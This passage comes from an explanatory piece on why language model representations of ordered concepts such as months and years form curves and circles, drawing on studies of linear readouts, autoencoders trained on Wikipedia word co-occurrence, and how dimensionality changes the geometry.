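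Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a functional reason for the curvature. A linear readout from an arc can recover little more than the position itself. If the curve winds through more dimensions, a linear readout can also compute other functions of the position, such as its square, which the next layer of a network may need. They also find curves in models other than Gemma. Colours and calendar dates form loops in an OpenAI embedding model, and twentieth-century years form a curve in GPT-2 small, where their positions along the curve have a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

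Word vectors computed from M* also have this curvature, although no later layer uses them, so it can arise without being useful to a later layer. Both causes could still operate in a transformer. Comparing vectors over short intervals might help distinguish the two accounts. Modell and colleagues assume that cosine similarity is a smooth function of squared distance, and prove that length along the curve is then proportional to distance on the underlying scale. Over short intervals, the distance between two vectors is then proportional to the interval, so halving the interval halves the distance. With an exponential kernel, the distance is proportional to the square root of the interval, so halving the interval reduces the distance by only 29%. The comparison would need many closely spaced points and vectors that keep enough modes, because dropping the high-frequency modes smooths the curve.

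Results from models that do not factorise M* also support a statistical origin. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on lists of which words occur in Wikipedia passages. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the month vectors formed a circle. Principal component analysis of the months' occurrences, without a network, also gave a circle. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the two words helped to reconstruct each other. Karkada and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who trained transformers on graphs and found that the geometry captured the leading eigenvectors of the table of links.

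However, the statistics alone don't determine the shape. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation as the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, a linear autoencoder kept the circle, but one that set negative outputs to zero arranged the features in opposite pairs. With twelve, the features were all perpendicular to one another and no longer formed a circle. In the Wikipedia models, words with related meanings clustered at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but the clusters returned when training penalised large weights.
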